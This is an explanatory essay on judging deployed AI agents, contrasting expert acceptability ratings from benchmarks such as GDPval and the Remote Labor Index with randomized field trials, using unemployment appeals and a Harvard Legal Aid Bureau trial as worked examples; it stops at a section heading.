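# Judging deployed AI agents by field-trial outcomes rather than expert acceptability ratings

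## Two ways to judge an AI agent's work

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a document editor. As people give agents work that professionals used to do, someone has to judge the quality of that work. One way is to ask experts to rate what the agent produced. The other is to run a randomized trial, which compares outcomes for people who get the agent's help with outcomes for people who do not.

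An unemployment appeal is a simple example. A state agency refuses a worker's claim for benefits because the employer reports that the worker quit. The worker appeals, and an AI agent reads the file, drafts a statement, lists the documents to request and prepares questions for the employer's witness. An experienced lawyer reads the papers and calls them good. Some weeks later a judge hears the appeal, and the worker wins or loses. The lawyer's opinion does not determine that result, since the worker may lose with excellent papers or win with papers that made no difference.

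### Ratings, outcomes and trials

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used systems, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the existing definitions nebulous and apply four tests instead. An agent must make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, and it must break a high-level goal into smaller ones, which in practice means managing at least three tool calls by itself. It must also have write access to a computer, so that it can change things in the world, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. A deployed agent is one that people already use for real work. Staufer and colleagues exclude agents confined to one field, such as legal analysis, but only to limit the scope of their survey. An appeals agent open to the public is still deployed in the ordinary sense.

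An acceptability rating is an expert's judgment that a piece of work is good enough to use, or as good as a professional's. England and Wales have rated human lawyers this way since 2005. Under the Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026), an experienced practitioner reads a random sample of 12 case files from a legal aid provider and rates its work from 1 (Excellence) to 5 (Failure in Performance), with 3 (Threshold Competence) as the pass mark. The reviewer considers what information the lawyers gathered, what advice they gave and what they did next. The reviewer does not use a formula, and good work in some files does not necessarily make up for poor work in others. The indicators of excellence include the skilled use of tactics "in an attempt to ensure the best outcomes for Clients", but not whether the client won. This is fair to lawyers, who do not control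 judges' decisions, but it means that a firm could earn the top rating while losing most of its cases.

Developers rate AI systems in much the same way. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues give the example of a helpline for pregnant women. Evaluators compare the AI's replies with ideal answers written by humans and score them for relevance, empathy and completeness. When one user reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, the AI replies that these symptoms need medical attention and that it will connect her to a nurse. This reply scores 14 out of 15. The score doesn't measure whether a nurse picks up or whether the woman recovers.

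In a blind rating, the expert scores the work without knowing whether a person or an AI made it. This keeps the expert's opinion of AI out of the score, but the expert is still judging the work itself.

All of these ratings are process measures, which assess how well someone did the work. An outcome is what happens to the person served, such as winning an appeal, keeping a home or recovering from an illness. The distinction comes from medicine, where the physician Avedis Donabedian sorted measures of quality into structure, process and outcome. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), still uses that scheme and describes process measures as showing what a provider does to maintain or improve health. People have long argued about which kind of measure should count for more. McAuliffe's *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (1979)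 began with a 1974 policy statement from the Institute of Medicine whose first conclusion was that "quality should be measured by results". The practical worry is that process measures do not always correlate with outcomes like mortality, which AHRQ's *Organizing Quality Measures by Type* lists among the scheme's drawbacks.

A field trial measures outcomes directly, in real use. Evaluators randomly assign some people to get the help being tested and the rest to a control group, which may well get something else instead. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) points out that the alternative to an AI product could be a simpler chatbot, a human teacher or a paper form, and evaluators have to choose and describe it. The choice matters because an appeals agent that does much better than no help might do no better than a good leaflet.

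### From good papers to a won appeal

Even good papers from the agent can turn a loss into a win only if the claimant receives and uses them, the judge responds to them, and the claimant would otherwise have lost.

Delivery can fail for ordinary reasons, such as when the claimant moves, changes phone number or never opens the message. Even a good draft doesn't help a claimant who misses the hearing as a result. In Washington State, the hearings office may deny an appeal if the claimant misses the hearing because of an out-of-date address, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *Appeal hearings and proceedings*.

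Other claimants receive the papers and do little with them. The State of Connecticut's *Where can I get help with my appeal?* tells claimants that witnesses and written proof are the most important part of an appeal. An agent can list the coworkers who saw what happened, but the claimant has to call them and persuade them to testify. The Center for Global Development gives a similar example from health, in which someone with an unhealthy diet talks to a chatbot every day but eats as before. Heavy use of a product is weak evidence that people are acting on what it provides.

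The judge may also have no room to respond to a well-prepared case. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012), which reports a randomized trial of free representation, explains that in Massachusetts a worker who quit has to show good cause for leaving, while an employer who fired someone has to justify the firing. If a worker quit without good cause, even a well-organized file can leave the judge with no grounds to rule in the worker's favor.

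The last way to fail is the easiest to overlook, because the claimant gets the papers, uses them and wins, but would have won anyway. This can happen because the tribunal already does much of what an advocate would do. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary from a research center that promotes randomized trials, describes hearings in which officials collect the first documents and the judge opens the questioning. It can also happen because, as Greiner and Pattanayak suggest, a service that waits for people to phone may draw unusually capable and motivated clients, who need it least.

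An expert rating assesses the quality of the papers at the start of this chain. This is useful early on because wrong advice can do harm and an unreliable system is unlikely to help anyone, so Abrol and colleagues want funders to ask for expert scoring before they ask for a trial. But the rating doesn't measure the later links, and the last of them is a fact about claimants and courts that can't be learned from the papers.

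### What randomization estimates

A little notation makes the last link precise. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. For any claimant, let Y(1) be the result with the agent's help and Y(0) the result without it. The effect of the help on that claimant is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the help turns a loss into a win and 0 if the result is the same either way. Nobody can observe this number for one person, because each appeal happens once, either with the help or without it. What a study can estimate is the average:

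average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Comparing people who had help with people who did not fails to isolate the effect of the help, because the two groups differ in other ways. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings have reason to pick strong cases. Some legal aid offices also look for strong cases, while others look for cases in which they expect to make a difference. Claimants who find help may be more persistent, which is also useful at a hearing. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of studies built on such comparisons and concluded that one cannot say in general whether they overstate or understate lawyers' usefulness.

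Random assignment removes the problem because a coin toss doesn't depend on the strength of a case or the character of the claimant, so the two groups are alike on average in everything except the help. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* uses this reasoning and treats impact evaluation as separate from testing a system against technical benchmarks. The control group's win rate estimates the average Y(0) for everyone in the trial, including the people who got the help, and the helped group's win rate estimates the average Y(1). Subtracting the first rate from the second estimates the average effect.

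An expert rating scores the papers. It doesn't measure Y(0), a claimant's outcome without the agent's help, because every claimant in the exercise had that help. It also doesn't measure Y(1), the outcome with that help, because the expert can finish rating before the judge begins.

### One hundred claimants

Greiner and Pattanayak divide potential clients into those who will lose even with a lawyer, those who will win even without one, and those for whom a lawyer makes the difference. How much good a service can do depends on the share of its clients in the third group. In a hypothetical example, 100 claimants go to an easy tribunal, where most people win unaided, and 100 go to a hard one, where few do.

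| Claimant | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Easy tribunal | Hard tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins with or without help | 1 | 1 | 0 | 72 | 30 |
| Loses with or without help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wins only with help | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 50 |

Suppose lawyers judge 95% of the agent's papers acceptable. At the easy tribunal, the agent can add at most 8 wins, because help can change the result for only 8 claimants. Raising the rating to 100% would not raise that limit. With the same papers and rating, the agent can add up to 50 wins at the hard tribunal.

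These are upper limits, because some claimants may not receive the papers or use them properly. Suppose 90% of claimants receive the papers, 80% of those use them properly, and only acceptable papers can change a result. If these rates hold equally for the claimants whose result help can change, the agent succeeds with 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%, of them. That is 5 to 6 extra wins at the easy tribunal and about 34 at the hard one.

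Counting wins only among the people who got help doesn't show how much the agent helped. If the agent saved every claimant it could, 80 of its 100 claimants would win at the easy tribunal (72 + 8) and 80 at the hard one (30 + 50). A provider that tracked only its own clients would see an 80% success rate at both. It would need a control group to find out that the agent caused 8 of the wins at the easy tribunal and 50 at the hard one.

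Greiner and Pattanayak mention in a footnote that another group may exist: claimants who would win alone but lose with a lawyer. This could happen if a judge questions witnesses actively when a claimant is alone but less actively when a lawyer is present. For these claimants, Y(1) − Y(0) is −1. If 3 of the 72 easy winners were like this, the most the agent could add would fall from 8 wins to 5. A trial would measure that net figure, so it could not by itself distinguish 8 people helped and 3 harmed from 5 helped and none harmed.

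The example also shows that a disappointing trial doesn't prove the agent did poor work. An agent that adds few wins at the easy tribunal may be doing excellent work for people who would have won without it. Greiner and Pattanayak stress that measuring the effect of representation is not the same as measuring the quality of the lawyering.

### Reading a trial's result

A trial includes a limited number of people, so the groups' results will differ somewhat by chance alone. A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose a trial at the easy tribunal puts 100 claimants in each group, and 80 win with the agent against 72 without it. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 20, so the agent could be helpful, useless or even slightly harmful. At the hard tribunal, 80 wins against 30 would give an interval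 of about 38 to 62 points, which is strong evidence that the agent helped.

The "95%" describes how the method performs over many studies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of them on average would contain the true effect. They also warn against treating a result that is not statistically significant (here, an interval that includes zero) as proof of no effect. In a small trial, noise can hide even a large effect.

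To measure the effect of offering help, researchers compare outcomes for everyone who was offered it with outcomes for everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Medical researchers call this "intention to treat". Greiner and Pattanayak report that many readers of their drafts objected surprisingly strongly to counting people who never opened the papers. They reply that the offer is the part a provider controls, since it can decide whom to approach but cannot ethically force anyone to accept or stop anyone from finding help elsewhere. Only the offer is assigned at random, so the groups are comparable only when people are grouped by whether they received it.

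The effect of use is the difference that using the help makes, and estimating it takes further assumptions. If an offer raises the win rate by 6 percentage points, 60% of the people offered the agent use it, and nobody in the control group does, then the effect among users is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points. That holds only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. The effect is harder to estimate when control group members find similar help on their own, which they could easily do with a public AI agent. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because it brings back the differences in persistence and case strength that random assignment removed. For a state deciding whether to send the agent's papers to every claimant, the relevant figure is the 6 points, which already accounts for people who never open the messages.

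## What blind expert ratings of AI work measure

An expert asked whether a piece of work is good might compare it with a colleague's work, decide whether a client would pay for it, or give it a mark out of nine. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of such judgments of AI work, and AI often does well in them. How well a score measures usefulness depends on what the raters saw and which question they answered.

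### Four ways of asking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs and completed them, taking about seven hours per task. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation then read the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged its work at least as good as the professional's. The best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those remain the newest scores for leading models, since *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists no GDPval result.

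Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, also used unlabeled pairs. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours, and the researchers picked 40. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written, aiming for three minutes of writing and no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, a few of them between two AI answers, and each time chose the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning. The researchers did not measure whether students learned from either kind of answer, and they call for randomized trials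 to find out.

Raters in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) know which work is human because it is labeled as the reference, so their ratings are not blind. The index contains 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data visualizations, most of which clients had already paid for. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained workers and subject experts review the brief, the professional's work and the AI's work. They judge whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each project has three raters, and the majority decides.

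The best agent's pass rate was 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026 it had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from one of the index's two developers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better test conditions account for some of the rise. The first agents typically had an hour per project, while those in the mid-2026 update had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to critique their drafts.

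*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, collected ratings of AI work only. It started with job tasks from a US Department of Labor database, and an AI model wrote short, specific examples of each. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 then answered them. The study collects data in waves, so sample sizes differ between versions. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The raters, recruited through an online survey platform, needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each scored five AI answers from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see them, with 7 meaning usable without edits. The answers scored 7 or higher in 60% of cases, ranging from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair.

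The ratings were blind in the sense that the researchers did not tell these raters that AI had written the answers, though raters who had used a chatbot might have guessed. The bigger limitation is that the raters saw no human answers. A score of 8 means "comparable to an average worker" as the rater imagines one, and nobody knows how often real workers' answers would have scored 7.

Expert ratings of the same model can vary widely with the method. In 2026, experts who compared GPT-5.5's work with a professional's rated it at least as good in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and in 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks differ greatly, since GDPval consists mostly of research and writing while the index leans toward design, video and 3D modeling. The instructions to raters also differ greatly. Neither figure is a general measure of how often the model's work is good enough.

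### Appearance and length

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognized some models by their style, even with the labels removed. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who dislikes or admires AI could have let those clues influence their ratings.

Presentation also directly affects scores. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling it to check its files, view each page as an image and avoid unusual characters. The squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first in the original study and stood out for layout and other aesthetic qualities, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy.

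Whether an expert's rating should depend on appearance varies with the work. A client who commissions slides has good reason to care how they look. But a lawyer reviewing a claimant's statement for an unemployment appeal might mark it down for a clumsy layout that would make no difference to the judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index get experts to think like a paying customer instead of reacting to surface features.

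Attractive images can also hide bad work. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. The Center for AI Safety notes that catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, so a rater in a hurry could have passed the work.

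Salinas and colleagues measured surface features of each answer, including its length, readability and use of questions and guiding steps to support the student. The law professors chose longer answers more often. They were less likely to choose answers that were easier to read or had more of the supportive features. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding words would win votes. The AI also won more often than the researchers predicted from these features. Content probably explains some of the remaining advantage, but so could polish that simple counts don't pick up.

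The result for supportive features is the most relevant to outcomes. A tutor who replies with a question makes the student do some of the thinking, which many teachers believe helps learning. If they are right, the professors' preferences may partly reflect how satisfying an answer is to read rather than how well it teaches. The study can't settle this because it recorded which answers professors chose and did not measure what students learned from them.

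### What agreement between raters shows

When experts disagree about the same work, a score depends partly on who did the grading. Patwardhan and colleagues coded each judgment as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with judgments H₁ and H₂, they defined agreement as:

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between human experts was 71%. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to full agreement. When new experts rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings.

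The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between raters, but almost every project failed at the time, so chance alone would produce nearly as much. Two raters who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of the time. Comparing two AI deliverables was a harder test, on which raters agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on the pass mark to fall as AI work improved. At a pass rate of 41%, random judgments would match only 52% of the time, so 94% agreement on today's best agents would be much stronger evidence of reliability than it was in 2025.

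The same arithmetic applies to the law professors, who agreed on about 77% of policy questions and about 65% of hypothetical cases. If every professor chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time, regardless of which two answers were compared, two professors would agree about 64% of the time. This rough benchmark suggests that a shared preference for the AI could explain most of the agreement on hypotheticals, while on policy questions the professors seem to have responded to the same qualities in particular answers. Salinas and colleagues use a separate minimum for each question and draw the stronger conclusion that the professors share a professional standard on both kinds of question.

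If experts share a standard for good work, averaging many ratings gives a precise estimate of how well the AI meets it, but doesn't test whether the standard is right. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each model, which is enough to average out much of the variation between individual raters. But if most experts in a field overvalue thoroughness, averaging their ratings won't remove that bias.

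It also matters who the experts are. The law professors and the GDPval graders had long careers in the fields they judged, while the MIT survey required only six months in a job, though Mertens and colleagues discarded and re-collected about 43% of their initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems. Even in the law study, only 16 of the 60 professors invited agreed to take part, and professors at top-ranked schools were overrepresented.

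### Where the line falls

An acceptability rating turns a judgment of quality into a yes or a no, so someone has to decide where to put the line. The MIT scores show how much this matters, because the same 60,845 ratings support very different headlines:

| Lowest score counted as a success | What the score means | Share of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Useful, at least after edits | 90% or more |
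| 7 | Usable without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

Mertens and colleagues report the lower three rows. The first row follows from their summary statistics, which put the 10th percentile score at 4. The right cutoff score depends on how the work will be used. A state that sends an agent's papers straight to claimants needs papers that work without edits, while a legal aid lawyer who revises every draft anyway can use many that score 5.

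The result also depends on how ties are counted. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 beat the professional in 50% of GDPval comparisons and tied in another 21%, so it did at least as well in 71%. They prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on good human work. Salinas and colleagues asked the law professors to choose even when two answers seemed equivalent, so the 75% figure measures how often they chose the AI's answer, but not how much better they thought it was.

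The result of a comparison also depends on the quality of the human work. The professors' answers were quick replies written without research, which is realistic for office hours but easier to beat than a carefully prepared handout. Work that loses a comparison can still be usable, and such a loss might not matter in everyday use. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts sort GPT-5's losses by seriousness, the experts most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's.

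### Tasks supplied ready-made

Peer reviewers of legal aid files check what information the lawyer gathered, but most ratings of AI work don't cover this. GDPval's prompts include the full context, and the MIT examples, at about 150 words each, contain everything needed for an answer. The law professors submitted clear questions of the kind students ask, which are probably easier to answer than what a confused student would say.

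Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the preparation helps. They shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may well be better at this, but a test that supplies the context can't measure whether they are.

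In an unemployment appeal, the outcome could depend on whether the agent asks for the right evidence. Suppose a claimant says she quit because of her hours. A good adviser asks what changed, learns that her employer moved her to nights without warning, and asks whether she has the text message that announced it. If the test file already contains the message, the agent only has to write it up, and experts could rate its statement as excellent without learning whether it would have asked.

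These tests exclude some kinds of work. GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and other work that needs contact with a client, as well as team projects and most legal work. It also excludes work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimization, where the client finds out weeks later whether the freelancer's work moved a website up in search results. That exclusion makes sense for a benchmark that needs prompt grades, but it removes the jobs in which the quality of the work and its result are easiest to tell apart.

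Brand and Burnham still expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, though more for AI that assists with separate tasks than for AI that replaces whole jobs. This seems reasonable, since a model that writes better reports from complete files will usually be more useful to someone who has complete files.

### Rare serious errors

An agent can get a high average rating and still make errors that nobody would accept. For example, experts might accept 95% of the appeal papers written by each of two agents. The first agent's rejected papers are clumsy but still usable, while a few of the second's tell the claimant there is no need to attend the hearing. Both agents get the same acceptability rating, but the second could make people lose appeals they would have won without its help.

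Some studies check for dangerous mistakes. In the review of GPT-5's losses, raters judged the work catastrophic in about 3% of ratings, meaning it was harmful or dangerously wrong, as when it gives a wrong diagnosis or recommends fraud. GPT-5 lost no more than about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up fewer than 2 in every 100 pieces of its work. The review covered only work that lost, so it could have missed a polished report that won its comparison despite a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money professionals could save by trying a model first, but acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

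The law professors' harm flags record their opinions that an answer would mislead a student or hinder learning, so they are predictions of harm rather than observations. The averages also hide a wide range of harm rates for individual professors' answers, from 1% to nearly 40%. Replacing the weakest professor with the AI would therefore be a very different decision from replacing the best.

Small samples make rare errors easy to miss. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in every 500 cases, the chance that 220 test cases contain none is (499/500)²²⁰, or about 64%. If 100,000 claimants used the same agent, it would make about 200 such mistakes. When Mazeika and colleagues rechecked 50 projects for AI work that raters had wrongly rejected, they found none, but could conclude only that the rate of such errors was probably below 5.8%. A field trial with a few hundred participants could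 miss rare harms just as easily, so they are not a reason to prefer trials to ratings. It is better to search for dangerous errors deliberately, with cases chosen to provoke them.

### The case for ratings

The most obvious advantage of ratings over trials is speed. Raters on the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project that had taken a professional many hours. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes for a first review, about a quarter of the time the work itself took, at an estimated cost of $86 per review. Raters don't have to wait for a hearing or the end of a school year. AI models change within months, so by the time a two-year trial ends, the system it tested may no longer be in use.

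Automated graders can make ratings even cheaper, with some loss of accuracy. Salinas and colleagues found that the AI model Llama-4 Maverick matched the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor did, and used it to rank systems that no human had graded. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge ranked the models well but put GPT-5.5's pass rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human raters. These results suggest that automated graders are more useful for comparing two versions than for deciding whether either is good enough.

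Experts can also rate work before anyone relies on it, so a wrong diagnosis in a test file harms nobody. A field trial exposes real people to any mistakes the system still makes.

Reviewers can also say what went wrong. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written reasons from about 400 evaluations and found that 17.6% of the AI's deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality. Some had more than one of these faults. Developers can act on such findings immediately, as the GDPval team did with the black squares. A trial that found no increase in appeals won would not show whether the agent had misread the law or sent files that wouldn't open.

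Ratings are also far more sensitive to changes in the work. Recall the easy tribunal, where help can change the result for only 8 of every 100 claimants, 90% of claimants receive the papers and 80% of those use them properly. Suppose a new version of the agent raises the share of acceptable papers from 80% to 95%. The extra wins per 100 claimants are:

8 × (0.95 − 0.80) × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.86

A trial comparing the two versions would need about 37,000 claimants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference. An expert could detect the improvement in quality with the same reliability by reading fewer than 100 sets of papers from each version. Expert ratings are therefore the better tool for a team deciding which version to release. But ratings can't show that the improvement produces less than one extra win per 100 claimants. An expert could be asked to predict that number,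 but the answer would be a forecast rather than a rating of the papers.

Some faults matter even when they don't change the result. A claimant may win even though the statement misquotes a witness, and a field trial would count that case as a success. An expert reviewer would catch the misquotation, and a legal aid office has good reason to want it caught. Experts can also rate work from real use as well as artificial tasks, as they did with clinical notes in the Kenyan clinic trial described later.

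A rating comes closest to replacing an outcome when the person who receives the work also decides whether it succeeded. Someone who commissions a logo mostly wants one they like, so a rater who knows what clients accept is judging something very close to the final result. A rating of work on an unemployment claim is further from the result, because the worker wants benefits and a judge who may never have seen the rater's criteria decides whether to grant them.

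## A trial of free representation in unemployment appeals

The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau gives free legal help to low-income people in the Boston area. Law students run it under the supervision of a clinical professor and several instructors. During the years of the trial, about four students applied for every place. Unemployment appeals suited the students because the cases move quickly and can't settle, so most end in a hearing where a student gets to question witnesses.

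Between 2008 and 2010 the Bureau let Greiner and Pattanayak decide by lottery which callers it would offer to represent. It hoped to learn which kinds of case benefited most from its help. Greiner and Pattanayak believed that the students did good work, judging by their talent, training and supervision and the Bureau's reputation. An official who decided these appeals told them that "the Harvard kids know their cases." Such opinions would lead most people to expect the Bureau to win appeals that claimants would otherwise lose, though they fall short of acceptability ratings because nobody scored the Bureau's files as peer reviewers do in England and Wales.

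### The hearings and the lottery

In Massachusetts, a state claims adjuster contacts the worker and the employer, collects documents and makes the first decision on benefits. The losing side can appeal to a judge, who hears the evidence afresh. Greiner and Pattanayak watched three of these hearings. Each time, the judge went through the adjuster's documents, then questioned each side's witnesses before anyone else did. Two of the three hearings took less than an hour.

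The students prepared for the hearings much as lawyers prepare for a trial. They copied the state's file, interviewed the client, looked for witnesses, researched the law and rehearsed the client for questioning. They usually wrote to the employer for its records, but sometimes had the client ask instead, because a letter from the Bureau might prompt the employer to bring a lawyer. They often also wrote a legal memorandum, which an expert reviewer might have admired. But some judges didn't read written arguments until they had drafted a decision, because they feared confusing the arguments with the testimony.

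More claimants wanted help than the Bureau could represent. When a claimant phoned, a student did the usual screening interview, explained the study and asked for consent. Only two or three of more than 200 eligible callers refused. The researchers then assigned the case at random, usually within a day. Of the 207 claimants in the analysis, 78 got an offer of representation and 129 got the names and phone numbers of other legal services. The state supplied the results from its own records, so the researchers didn't have to track claimants down.

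The chance of an offer varied with the academic calendar. It was generally 50% or 75% at the start of a semester, when students wanted cases, and fell as low as 15% for a few summer cases. The researchers weighted each case to correct for this. The two groups were similar on nearly everything the researchers recorded, including the students' ratings of case strength, but 60% of the offered group were men, compared with 46% of the control group. Adjusting for that difference did not change the conclusions.

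### Wins and waiting times

| | Offered representation | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Won the appeal | 76.4% | 71.7% |
| Won, among claimants the state had first refused | 70% | 65% |
| Average days from interview to decision | 53.1 | 37.3 |
| Average days, among claimants the state had first refused | 45.9 | 37.6 |
| Had a representative | over 90% | about 39% |

The offer raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to +16. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Greiner and Pattanayak assumed the offer made no difference to anyone and simulated the lottery 500,000 times. About half of the simulated lotteries produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

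A second analysis used a statistical model that included claimants' background characteristics, such as education and whether they had quit or been fired, to make the estimate more precise, and gave an interval of −6 to +9 points. Greiner and Pattanayak preferred this narrower range and concluded that any benefit was unlikely to be large. That conclusion depends on how well the model describes the data. In simulations without a model, a true gain of 10 points produced a gap as small as the observed one about 20% of the time, and a true gain of 15 points did so about 5% of the time. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against a 15-point gain but does not rule out a 10-point one, which many legal aid offices would consider well worth having.

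Settling the question would have taken a much larger trial, with roughly 1,200 claimants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 72% to 77%. The Bureau also hoped to find the cases where it helped most, which was even harder. Greiner and Pattanayak divided the data in more than a dozen ways and found no group of claimants for whom both methods of analysis showed a significant benefit. The results for women, Black claimants and people who had been fired came close to significance under one method. The researchers offered these groups as ideas for future study, since checking enough subgroups will turn up a promising one by chance.

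The evidence of delay was much stronger. Decisions took about 16 days longer in the offered group, and a gap that large arose in fewer than 1 in 100 of the imaginary lotteries. The 16-day figure comes from averages on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very slow cases. The plain averages differ by about 11 days. Greiner and Pattanayak think the delay arose because representatives ask for postponements to investigate and prepare. *Free legal services*, a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises the possibility that part-time students were slower than other representatives would be. The trial can't test this because it did not randomly assign anyone to a full-time lawyer.

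Delay matters in these cases because unemployment benefits are meant to replace wages while someone looks for work. A worker wrongly denied benefits gets nothing until the appeal succeeds. The worker then receives full back pay, but may already have fallen behind on rent or taken a stopgap job. Federal rules call for states to decide 60% of such appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45 days. In 2009, during the recession, Massachusetts decided only 17% within 30 days and 45% within 45 days.

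The state had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the Bureau's clients, who would eventually win their appeals. For them, an offer of help could mean a longer wait for the same result. But the evidence of delay is weaker for this group than for the whole sample. Among the 126 claimants whom the state had first refused, the test based on repeated lotteries was inconclusive, while the other two methods found a delay. The researchers also measured when judges ruled rather than when checks arrived.

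When the worker had won the first decision and the employer appealed, benefits continued during the appeal, so a delay cost the worker nothing at first. But if the employer then won, the state had to try to recover the extra benefits it had paid during the delay. From 13 such cases, Greiner and Pattanayak roughly estimated these extra payments at $1,500 in a typical case.

### From the offer to actual representation

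Over 90% of the offered group had a representative, but so did about 39% of the control group, who found help from private lawyers, other legal aid offices or another law school's clinic. The offer therefore raised the share of claimants with representation by about 51 percentage points. Dividing the gain in wins by that figure, as in the earlier example of an offer and its use, estimates the effect of representation on those additional claimants:

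4.7 ÷ (0.90 − 0.39) = 4.7 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 9 percentage points

This calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that an offer changes a claimant's result only by changing whether the claimant has a representative. That would be false if the Bureau did better or worse than the lawyers some claimants would have found without it. The second is that no claimant went without a lawyer because of an offer if they would have found one after being turned down.

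Even if both assumptions hold, the answer is too uncertain to be useful. Dividing the ends of the first confidence interval by 0.51 gives a range from about −12 to +31 points. Greiner and Pattanayak's more elaborate analysis gave −14 to +23, which they called "so wide as to be useless." The 39% is also uncertain, because the state could not tell them whether claimants who withdrew had representation. The true figure could have been as high as 60%, and the same division would then give about 16 points instead of 9.

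For these reasons, the researchers drew no firm conclusion about whether representation helps people win. J-PAL's summary of the trial is less careful. It reports that using legal services did not affect the chance of winning, but the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

Some readers asked Greiner and Pattanayak to compare claimants who had representation directly with those who did not. They refused because they suspected that people who found a lawyer after the Bureau turned them down were unusually persistent "Go-Getters." The offered group contained such people too, but nobody could tell who they were, because everyone in it had an offer. The researchers tried to identify them from background characteristics, but had little success even with education.

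In a published response that Greiner and Pattanayak discuss, Bob Sable gave a different account of how some of the control group found help. He said students at the Bureau sometimes passed a claimant's details to another legal aid office, which then phoned the claimant, so the claimant didn't need to be unusually persistent. Greiner and Pattanayak answered that the students may have done this for the most sympathetic cases. If so, the comparison would still have been unfair, because those cases could also have been the easiest to win.

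### Earlier studies of lawyers

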